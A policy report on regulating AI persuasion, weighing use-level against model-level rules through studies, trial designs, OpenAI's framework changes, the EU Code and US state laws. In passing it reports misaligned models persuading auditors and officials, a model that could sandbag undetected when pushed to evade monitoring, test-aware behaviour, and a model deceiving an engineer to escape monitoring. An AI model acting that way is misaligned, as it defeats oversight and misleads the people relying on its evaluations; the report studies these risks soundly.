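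An outsider can also try to influence what an assistant tells people. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots did not recognise his race as a real election. To give them information about the race, he got himself and his opponents profiles on Ballotpedia, an election information website. Consultants now advise candidates to make sure they appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge store of web data.

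The Denver candidate probably left voters better informed, but someone could use the same method to spread a smear. The person with the harmful aim would then have neither built nor deployed the assistant.

People who favour use-level rules can answer most of this well by pointing out that running an assistant for hundreds of millions of people is itself a deployment, so the company is a deployer as well as a provider. The third premise still holds if we count it that way. But the "use" is then to answer whatever anybody asks, and a rule on such an open-ended use would be hard to tell apart from a rule on the model.

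### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A use-level rule that forbids deploying AI to persuade people for certain purposes would not cover an assistant that persuades people when nobody has asked it to.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* looked for unprompted persuasion in five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for advice. Given minimal instructions, the assistants used at least one persuasive technique from a list of 40 in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies. By comparison, 63.4 per cent of 372 popular human comments on the same posts contained at least one.

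This result is less alarming than it sounds. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69 per cent of the assistants' replies, and the list also includes encouragement and the use of evidence. Almost any helpful answer would use at least one of these techniques, and a long answer is more likely to do so than a short one. A language model did most of the labelling. The audit had no human users, so it can't show whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind.

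When the researchers told the assistants to persuade, logical appeal remained the most common technique and framing the second most common, although both became more frequent. The clearest difference was that the assistants encouraged users to reflect in only 4 per cent of replies, compared with about 21 per cent without the instruction. Ordinary advice and deliberate persuasion overlap so much that a rule could not easily separate them by technique.

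The audit also found that Alibaba's Qwen3 relied more than the other models on affirmation and positive emotion, and Claude Sonnet 4 more on logic and evidence. *Spontaneous Persuasion* attributes such differences to the developers' training choices. If this is right, it counts against the third premise, because someone who asks for help with depression will get a different kind of influence depending on which model answers, even if the deployers have identical aims.

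A charity could also mislead its donors without meaning to, just by choosing an inaccurate model. In the contest with human experts, some models' claims were more accurate on average than those of the human persuaders, while other models were far less accurate.

*Risks from AI persuasion* suggests how a developer might create such tendencies by accident. Training a model on simple customer feedback rewards it for telling people what they want to hear, which could reinforce their misconceptions.

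A use-level rule doesn't have to depend on anyone's intentions. It could hold the operator of a mental health app responsible if the app made its users' delusions worse, even if the operator hadn't intended that. This is probably the best answer to the objection that use-level rules miss persuasion nobody asked for. This approach works better for an app with one purpose than for a general assistant, whose provider would have to watch for harm on every subject users bring up.

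### Control by the provider

The company that controls a widely used model can influence many conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this is a danger even if everyone has equal access to the best AI. When two campaigns rent the same model, its provider can still favor one by deciding which positions the model will argue for, and would thereby gain power that would otherwise go to the campaigns.

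This kind of influence doesn't require much persuasive ability. Suppose an assistant has 20 million users in a country, and a slight slant in its answers changes the vote of one in 1,000. That would change 20,000 votes, almost 12 times as many as the text-message campaign could expect at best, even though the assistant is 100 times less likely to change the mind of each person who talks to it. A limit on how persuasive a model may be would therefore do little to prevent such influence.

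Users can check for slant by comparing assistants from rival companies, and journalists can put the same question to all of them. But a slant that changes one vote in 1,000 would be hard to spot in any single answer, and competition wouldn't help if the leading companies shared an interest, such as avoiding regulation.

Cheap persuasion could also spread power more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest it might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. But these groups could do this only if a provider let them use its model for persuasion, or they could run a good enough open model themselves.

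Deliberately slanting an assistant is a use in the ordinary sense, and a law could forbid it as one. So this objection doesn't refute the case for use-level rules, but it does show that they must cover providers, who have the biggest audiences.

### Models with aims of their own

In all the trials described so far, a person chose what the AI should argue for. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, might use persuasion to pursue those aims. The third premise would then be false, because the harmful aim would be the model's own.

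*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful misaligned AI could influence an official both directly and through the official's close allies, constituents and social media, shaping almost everything the official hears. According to the post, the truth probably would not win out, because people are bad at changing their minds about something that everyone they trust believes. The post also argues that a second AI arguing the other side probably would not reliably solve the problem.

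Hackenburg and colleagues raise the narrower possibility that a misaligned model might influence its auditors. Simon's point about attention is not reassuring here, because an auditor's job is to read what the model writes.

One reason to doubt the more extreme scenarios is that politicians already rely on expert advisers with their own biases and interests. Democracies have survived the problems this causes, and they may also cope with biased AI advisers as long as officials can follow the arguments and consult someone else. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates the danger from persuasion, as distinct from misalignment in general, at roughly a tenth of that from the standard misalignment scenarios. It also notes that an AI capable of superhuman strategic planning would have ways to gain power other than manipulation.

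There is no direct evidence on how well a model would persuade people in pursuit of its own aims. But anyone who takes seriously the possibility that it would do so can't rely only on rules about how models are used, because a misaligned model might do harm even in a permitted use.

### Whether anyone can see the use

The fourth premise tells regulators to look at whatever separates harmful cases from harmless ones. But a factor that both have in common can still make the harm worse. As a rough guide:

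harm = people contacted × share who reply × extra share who sign × average loss.

Suppose the lender texts a million people, 1.7 per cent reply, the model adds 12 percentage points to the share who sign, and each extra borrower loses £2,000 on average:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.12 × £2,000 = £4.08 million.

Halving the model's persuasive effect would halve the harm, and so would halving the number of people the lender contacts. But a less persuasive model would also raise less money for the charity. The case for judging risk by use therefore depends on how much limiting the model's ability would hinder its beneficial uses, and on whether regulators can find the harmful ones.

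Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) argues that people often can't detect when a chatbot is manipulating a user. Journalists can expose a misleading political advert because other people see it too, but only the user sees a chatbot conversation. The article imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout, her sleep problems and the cost of her divorce. The hospital is short of staff, and she asks the chatbot whether she should take extra shifts at a reduced rate. If it nudges her to accept, neither she nor anyone outside the hospital may ever know.

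This also limits what Tadepalli's evidence can show. He looked at elections and social media, where outsiders can see the messages or the results. A chatbot that quietly sold bad loans would not have turned up in either.

The provider can often see more. OpenAI could report on covert influence operations because the operations used its service. A regulator could therefore require providers to look out for certain uses, though this would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Such a requirement wouldn't work for a lender that runs an open model on its own computers, so the regulator would have to rely there on complaints, inspections or records that the lender must keep.

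### Which objections need a general ability

The argument for judging risk by use relies on persuasion being dual-use, but not on it being "general" in any other sense. Opponents of this argument don't always have to assume that persuasion is general either.

| Objection | Does it need a general ability? |
|---|---|
| Assistants already have an audience | No. Breadth only adds to the subjects on which they can influence people. |
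| Models persuade without instructions | Partly. They must acquire the ability without anyone intending it, either as a by-product of general ability or through training for something else. |
| Providers can tilt many conversations | Only to tilt many subjects. A provider with one cause could manage with a narrow ability. |
| A model might persuade for its own ends | Usually. It would probably need to influence engineers, auditors and officials on different subjects. |
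| Harmful uses are hard to see | No. |

The origin of the ability to persuade matters most when an assistant persuades without being asked to. If the ability comes mainly from feedback training, a developer could reduce it by changing the feedback. If it comes with general capability, which seems to account for most of the effect in trials so far, every capable assistant will have it.

None of the objections depends on a common factor behind persuasive ability in different domains. A company could slant its assistant's answers about an election whether or not the same model was also the best at selling loans.

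## How to test for risk under each view

The number of persuasion trials a company needs to run before releasing a model depends mainly on whether persuasion has a common factor. If the best persuader on one task is also the best on the others, one standard trial with one threshold is enough. If not, each important use needs its own trial, with an audience, outcome and comparison suited to that use.

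### One trial or many

The standard trial could look much like the congestion-charge example. Every new model would argue for the same policies, and any model that shifted participants' views by more than, say, 15 points would need extra safeguards before release. With 2,000 participants at an assumed £5 each, the trial would cost £10,000. Because the test would be the same for every model, anyone could compare companies or follow the trend from year to year.

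The typical error of this approach is false reassurance about uses that the trial doesn't cover. Suppose a regulator flags the more persuasive half of all models on policy, but really wants to catch the better half at selling loans. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and are jointly normal, the share of the better sellers that the trial misses is

1/2 − arcsin(r) / π,

where r is the correlation between the two tasks.

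| Correlation between policy and sales | Better sellers that the trial misses |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 42% |
| 0 | 50% |

The same percentages apply to false alarms, which are flagged models in the worse half at selling. The trial is only a little better than a coin toss when the correlation is 0.25, roughly the average that Dementaviciute and colleagues found between automated tests.

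A developer could also lower a model's score without making the model any safer for borrowers. A model trained to refuse political persuasion would score close to zero on policy but might still sell loans as effectively as before.

Separate trials avoid these problems but require many more participants. Google DeepMind's manipulation study used about 10,000 people to test a single model. At that scale, a developer that released six models a year would need about 60,000 participants annually.

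Running many trials also produces more false alarms. If each of ten trials has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Cutting the chance to 0.5 per cent per trial brings the total back to about 5 per cent, but the tester then needs more participants to be equally sure of catching a harmful model. A harmful model could still pass every trial if the testers didn't think of the use that makes it harmful.

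### OpenAI's persuasion scale

OpenAI (2023) took something close to the one-trial approach in its first Preparedness Framework, the document it used to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. It planned to rate each model's persuasiveness on a four-level scale.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or to a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
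| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing one only if it rated High or below.

Giving each model one level for all persuasion makes sense only if there is a common factor. The levels also differ in how easily a trial can test them. Medium is fairly easy. AI easily beat random members of the public in the contest with human experts, so recent models are well past it. High is much harder, because a national campaigner's influence comes partly from a reputation and a following, which a short chat with a stranger can't reproduce. A model that beats world-champion debaters could be at either level, depending on who is judging. (OpenAI did describe its thresholds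 as speculative.)

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium, one level below what would have blocked their release.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains why the company dropped its persuasion category. The framework now covers only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria. The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the category: the Model Spec (its public rules for how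 models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The second version of OpenAI's safety framework most closely tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools available around 2021) and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't say which of these five criteria persuasion fails. The best argument for dropping persuasion from this group is probably that it isn't measurable in the required sense, since tests must closely track the potential for severe harm. Persuasion trials measure how much a model influences people who are already paying attention, which is only part of what determines the harm. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an anonymous AI safety researcher who also defended the change, partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before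 release.

Others were more doubtful. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. He thought it was unclear how this would work in politics. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that the decision does not account for context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or in authoritarian states. Her objection also applies to the old scale, because a single rating based on average adults would be a poor measure of the danger to a child.

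In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society may have to deal with persuasion at the Medium level, but not at the Critical level. He argues that an AI that could convince almost anyone of anything could convince them that it was harmless, and then nobody would try to undo the damage. Current models seem far from this, since their effects on opinion are much smaller and mostly fade.

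His objection that persuasion isn't even a "Research Category" is stronger. OpenAI created these categories for risks that don't yet meet its criteria but need further study, including of how to measure them. If persuasion was too hard to measure, that was a good reason to include it. One cheap trial for each major release would at least have shown how quickly models were becoming more persuasive.

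OpenAI's first framework counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as persuasion. The second version keeps both but puts them in Research Categories about AI systems that act without human direction or undermine their safeguards. OpenAI still plans to study whether a model could deceive its overseers, but the framework no longer covers whether it could sway voters.

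### Company testing in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company did so because its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and another model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The changes described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring, alignment and security, not persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework.

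OpenAI now relies more on its Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the document has five core values, including human agency, and that models should help users make their own decisions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), models should treat questions objectively, but users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. That exception seems to allow sales agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the document, so researchers still need to test how the models behave.

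OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, describes tests of whether Astra follows OpenAI's standards for users under 18. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations in six areas, including emotional reliance, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. These tests measure the model's propensity to follow the rules in its replies, but not whether teenagers who talk to it become dependent on it.

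In November, OpenAI named four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The tasks described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concern alignment, monitoring and training, and none is a persuasion trial.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported results on harmful manipulation for Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart of OpenAI's document. Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods with fuller results. They argue that developers should test manipulation in the high-stakes settings where people are likely to use a system, which amounts to the many-trials approach.

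Counting manipulative cues in transcripts would be cheaper than running trials with people. But the cue counts in the study did not reliably predict influence, so developers still have to do both.

### Choices in designing a trial

Most persuasion trials measure beliefs, partly because it is cheaper. Suppose a tester wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points. For opinions with a standard deviation of 20 points, this takes

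2 × (1.96 × 20 / 3)² ≈ 341 people per group.

For an action that about half of people take, it takes

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 2,134 people per group,

or about six times as many. Because the link between attitudes and actions is weak, a tester who is worried about sales should pay for the larger trial.

Simulated audiences are far cheaper than either. A language model can play the customer in thousands of conversations overnight. For the risks it still tracks, OpenAI runs automated tests first and can then order "deep dives", such as outside studies or tests by human experts. A similar approach could work for persuasion, with simulated customers helping to choose which instructions to try on people. However, OpenAI's rules allow it to clear a model on the automated tests alone, which would be risky for persuasion. Cheng and You's small model was far more persuasive to one simulated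 audience than to another, and either result could be very different from how real people would respond.

The tester also has to choose the model's instructions. Telling the model to persuade shows what a determined deployer could achieve, while ordinary instructions show what happens to people who use the product normally. Google DeepMind's gentler condition falls in between, because its instructions forbade deception but still gave the model a covert goal.

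If an assistant has no goal, a tester has no obvious direction in which to measure its effect. If it pushes half its users towards a risky fund and the other half towards a steady one, the average change could be zero. The tester would have to look at the spread of changes, or at whether people make worse choices than they would have without the assistant.

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whatever its instructions. OpenAI warns that this limits what its alignment tests of Astra can show. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. A model that deliberately underperformed in a persuasion trial would look safer than it was.

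The choice of comparison can change the answer even more. Suppose that 2 per cent of people take out a loan when the lender doesn't contact them, 6 per cent after seeing an advert, 11 per cent after talking to a salesman and 12 per cent after talking to the model. The model's effect is 10 percentage points compared with no contact, 6 with the advert and 1 with the salesman.

If the model only replaces the lender's sales staff, the relevant figure is 1 point. But if the staff talked to 1,000 people and the model talks to 100,000, most of those people would otherwise have heard no sales pitch, and the number of extra loans rises from 90 to 10,000. OpenAI accounted for this in its first framework by defining persuasive capability as the level of human persuasion that a model could provide at almost no cost.

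Finally, the tester can use the model as released or train it to persuade first. OpenAI originally promised to test models fine-tuned, or trained further, for misuse. The second version of its Preparedness Framework mentions fine-tuning mainly as a test for models whose weights the company plans to release, which would let anyone modify them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

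There is some reason to concentrate on open models when testing for persuasion, because the reward model in the Levers study helped them much more than it helped commercial ones. But a deployer can use a reward model without access to the weights, as long as it has several draft replies to choose from. A lender with good sales records could therefore apply the method to a commercial model, and a tester should try that too.

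### A plan for an assistant that also sells loans

Suppose a provider wants to offer one model to the public as a general assistant and to lenders as a sales agent. The provider could run four trials.

| Trial | Model and instructions | Participants | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General ability | As released, with the most persuasive instruction found in pilots | 2,000 adults | Opinions on ten policies | Chat about a neutral topic |
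| 2. Assistant | As released, with ordinary instructions and no goal | 4,000 adults | Choice of loan | Search engine |
| 3. Sales agent | As released, with a lender's instructions | 6,000 recent borrowers | Choice of loan | Lender's web page, and human sales staff |
| 4. Trained sales agent | The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 12 replies | 2,000 recent borrowers | Choice of loan | Same groups as trial 3 |

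In trials 2 to 4, participants play a game in which they have an unexpected bill and can borrow to pay it. Some loans are good value and others ruinous, and a bad choice costs them part of a £2 bonus. This lets researchers observe harmful decisions without anyone losing more than the bonus. Researchers would also check the transcripts of these trials for manipulative cues and false claims, since a model can treat people badly without changing what they choose.

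The provider should set its limits before seeing any results. For trial 3, it might decide that the agent must not increase the share of people who choose a ruinous loan by more than 3 percentage points, and that the whole 95 per cent interval for the increase must lie below that limit. Suppose 2,000 people in each group then choose as follows.

| | Web page | Human sales staff | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
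| Ruinous loan | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| Good-value loan | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| No loan | 50% | 40% | 36% |

The agent passes against the sales staff because it reduces ruinous loans by 2 points (interval from a 4.7-point reduction to a 0.7-point increase). It fails against the web page because it increases them by 4 points (interval from 1.4 to 6.6). The provider could let lenders replace their sales staff with the agent, as long as they didn't contact many more people, but it couldn't let them add the agent to a website that had no salesman before.

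The agent also sells 10 points more good-value loans than the web page, and a lender might argue that this makes up for the harm. Whether it does depends on how much each kind of loan helps or harms the borrower. If a good loan saves the borrower £300 and a ruinous one costs £2,000, then for every 100 customers the agent produces £3,000 of extra benefit and £8,000 of extra harm.

Failing trial 1 should lead to more testing, not automatically to a ban. A very high score would be a reason to test the assistant on other important subjects, such as voting and medical treatment, before releasing it to the public. If the agent passed trial 3 but failed trial 4, the provider could forbid lenders to select replies by how well they sell, though it would need a way to enforce that rule.

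The four trials need 14,000 participants, at a cost of £70,000. The human sales staff would hold 2,000 conversations, which at ten minutes each and £30 an hour adds £10,000. The Levers study had more than five times as many participants, so a plan of this size is realistic. The total cost would grow quickly if the provider repeated the trials for every country and kind of product.

The provider could find out whether all this is necessary by running trials 1 and 3 on several models and checking whether the two trials' results correlate. It would need quite a few models to estimate the correlation precisely. An observed correlation of 0.9 across ten models has a 95 per cent interval from 0.62 to 0.98, while across 20 models the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.96. If the correlation persisted among models of similar general ability, the provider could stop running the sales trial for every release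 and rely on the standard one, with an occasional check. If it didn't, the provider would have to keep testing the sales agent separately.

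## Rules aimed at the model

The provider in the last example could skip the trials and release its model anyway. A model-level rule would remove that choice for any model with certain properties, such as a large amount of training computation, whatever the provider's customers planned to do with it. Such a rule can require four main things, shown here as they might apply to persuasion.

- **Evaluation before release.** The provider measures how persuasive the model is and gives a regulator the results.
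- **Safeguards.** The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its replies or looks for accounts that misuse it.
- **Incident reports.** The provider tells the regulator within a fixed time about serious harm, such as a covert campaign that used the model to reach millions of voters.
- **Limits on access.** The provider offers the most persuasive version only to customers it has vetted, keeps the weights private or withdraws the model.

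### Why regulate providers

Models have far fewer providers than deployers. Thousands of lenders, charities and campaigns can rent the same model, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that the few companies supplying such models have immense market power. A regulator can inspect ten providers more easily than 10,000 lenders, and a safeguard that a provider adds reaches all its customers at once.

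Deployers also can't apply some safeguards themselves. A lender that rents a model usually can't test a version without safety training, or see what other customers are doing. A covert campaign might open 200 accounts and send a few harmless-looking messages from each. Only the provider could notice that the accounts are connected.

A provider can also test the model before anyone uses it, whereas a borrower who complains about a chatbot has already signed the loan.

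Most of these advantages disappear if the lender runs an open model on its own computers.

### Why general-purpose models make poor targets

Wang and colleagues accept that providers should bear some responsibility, but they think regulators should mostly avoid rules on general-purpose models. They argue that older, task-specific software for screening job applicants, borrowers or tenants raises similar concerns in each case, such as discrimination and the right to an explanation, so one set of rules can cover all of it. A general-purpose model might write children's stories, legal documents or computer code, which raise quite different concerns. These uses share little except technical properties of the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. They conclude that rules based on those properties end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

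They also doubt that regulators can rely on tests of the model alone. A test of hiring software has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and other people can repeat it. Tests of a general-purpose model tend to lack these advantages, and the results may change when a deployer gives the model new instructions or trains it further.

Their third concern is liability. The law rarely holds people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen, and a provider can't foresee most uses of its model. Similarly, we don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone.

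Finally, technical rules encourage evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method the rules didn't cover and that may be at least as risky.

The point about testing is only half right for persuasion. A persuasion trial has a clear target, a change in percentage points, and other researchers can repeat it, but the result depends heavily on the task and the comparison, as it did for the hypothetical loan agent. The telephone comparison is weaker, because a telephone doesn't compose the sales pitch and providers can foresee that people will use a chatbot to sell things.

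### Three conditions for a technical trigger

Wang and colleagues would still allow rules triggered by technical properties as a last resort, if three conditions hold:

1. Rules that ignore the technology and target conduct or its consequences are demonstrably impractical.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the technical rule exceed its harms.

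Their clearest candidate is biological weapons, where waiting for the harm could be disastrous. They don't apply the conditions to persuasion.

Rules on use seem practical for a lender, which has an address, a product, customers who can complain and records a regulator can demand. The EU already prohibits some manipulative practices regardless of the model used. Someone who favours model-level rules would reply that the hardest cases are different. A foreign intelligence service running fake accounts will ignore a rule on use, and when an assistant persuades people unprompted, no deployer has chosen the aim. But a rule on new models may not stop the intelligence service either, because it can switch to an open model. Rules on use are therefore impractical for some covert and unintended persuasion, but not for most commercial persuasion.

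**Is the risk severe, plausible and attributable to the technology?** The main argument that it is severe is scale. A slight slant in a popular assistant could change thousands of votes, and an election result is hard to undo. But OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, and the lender in the earlier calculation cost its customers about £4 million, which is serious but well within what ordinary financial regulators deal with.

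Plausibility is easier to accept, since randomised trials have shown that models change opinions and raise money, though there is little evidence so far of large effects outside trials. Attribution is harder. Wang and colleagues give the example of image generators that make fake intimate pictures of real people, where the technology produces the harm immediately, cheaply and at scale. AI persuasion is also cheap and fast, but human sales staff sell bad loans too. We can attribute to AI only the extra volume and any persuasive effect beyond that of the humans it replaces.

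The benefits of a duty to test easily exceed the harms. The four trials in the previous section would cost about £80,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, and they might reveal a dangerous product. A cap on persuasive ability would probably do more harm than good, because nobody has shown how to reduce that ability without making the model worse at explaining things, and the cap would also apply to the charity.

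The conditions work better when applied to each requirement separately than to model-level rules as a whole. For persuasion, they give some support to testing, monitoring and incident reports, but very little to a general limit on models' persuasive ability.

### The European Union

Some of the EU AI Act's rules for models cover persuasion. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other systems. A model that could only sell loans would fall outside this definition, however many people it persuaded.

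Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities"). The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on criteria such as its number of users.

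Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. According to the Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers.

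Under the Code, signatories must always assess four systemic risks. Three are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model and large-scale cyberattacks. The fourth is "harmful manipulation", defined as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, so the term is wider than this report's definition of manipulation.

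For this risk, a signatory has to do roughly the following:

1. Write scenarios of how the harm could happen.
2. Test the model, using instructions and further training at least as good as a likely misuser could manage. Outside evaluators usually have to test it too.
3. Compare the results with "risk tiers". These must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
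4. If the risk isn't acceptable, add safeguards and reassess, or else restrict or withdraw the model.
5. Send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but a company that follows the Code can't drop it from its risk assessment. The Code also takes more account of context than Wang and colleagues' criticism of model-level rules would suggest. Signatories have to consider how people are likely to use the model, and the Code's list of risk sources includes the number of users and the vulnerability of the people the model might affect.

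Each company writes its own tiers, so it could set the next one well beyond what its models can do. It would have to justify that choice to the AI Office, but officials have no agreed scale of persuasiveness to check it against.

The other is an exemption from outside evaluation for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, a model must score no higher than its predecessor on lightweight benchmarks, among other conditions. This may work for risks that lightweight tests measure well. For persuasion, Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the results of automated tests barely agree with one another, so a model could pass the company's chosen benchmarks even if it is better than its predecessor at persuading people.

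The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Persuasion would be a difficult subject for a first case, because the Commission would have to show that a provider's assessment was inadequate when there is no standard test for persuasion.

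### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and none of them covers persuasion as such. California passed the first, SB 53, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch". It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

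According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
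- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not mention persuasion or manipulation. The closest it comes is a clause that counts "theft by false pretense", which means getting someone's property by lying to them, as theft. The lender would fall outside almost every part of the definition because people run the business, the sales pitch may be true, and the £4 million loss is far too small and is spread over about 2,000 separate loans.

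New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds that a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, which excludes one of the few ways a persuasion campaign could plausibly cost $1 billion in a day.

The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as virtually identical to the other two. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. But the auditors will check whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, and the framework need not mention persuasion.

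The table gives a rough reading of how five cases would fare.

| Case | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A lender sells ruinous loans with truthful arguments | Not covered | Unlikely, unless it targets a large population |
| A covert campaign uses a model to swing a national election | Not covered | Covered |
| A provider slants its assistant's political answers | Not covered | Probably covered, but the provider assesses itself |
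| A model acting alone cheats investors out of $2 billion | Covered if it counts as a single incident | Probably covered |
| A model deceives an engineer to escape monitoring | Developer must report it if it materially increases catastrophic risk | Covered, mainly as loss of control |

The state laws could still help a little. Developers must publish any general restrictions on how people may use a new model, so a company that forbids political campaigning would have to disclose that. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but changing people's votes or opinions doesn't count as an incident under either law. To cover AI persuasion, a state would have to add a new kind of harm to its definition, because lowering the thresholds for deaths and damage would not be enough.

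### Testing the compute trigger

All three states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Going by the Levers study, that difference adds less than 2 points of persuasive effect, less than a good instruction can.

Small models trained to persuade are a harder test. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama from the Levers study, and its 405-billion-parameter relative, on about 15 trillion tokens each. For the small one, this gives

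6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

| Model | Training compute | Persuasive effect (points) | Over the EU's line? | Over the states' line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama | 7.2 × 10^23 | About 6 | No | No |
| Small Llama with a reward model choosing its replies | 7.2 × 10^23 | About 9 | No | No |
| Large Llama | 3.6 × 10^25 | About 9 (predicted from the trend) | Yes | No |

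The last two rows are about equally persuasive, but only the large Llama is over the EU's line. (The compute figure in the second row leaves out the reward model, which was itself a large model.)

California and New York count later training towards the total, but this makes almost no difference. Training the small Llama once through 50,000 sales conversations of 3,000 tokens each would take about 7.2 × 10^18 operations, or one hundred-thousandth of what its original training took. Using a reward model to choose between replies doesn't train the persuading model at all.

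Open-weight models leave another gap. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a lender retrains it to sell loans. California defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so the original developer qualifies but the lender doesn't. Even if the developer tested the model carefully before release, it might know nothing about the version that talks to borrowers.

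A model-level rule therefore matters most when a provider decides whether to publish a model's weights, because the provider can't recall them afterwards. The EU's Code lists keeping the weights private at first as a possible safeguard, and expects safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them through further training. A provider would struggle to meet that standard for persuasion, because anyone with enough data can add a reward model later.

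A compute trigger would also cover models that nobody uses to persuade. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the states' compute threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those may be built for coding or science.

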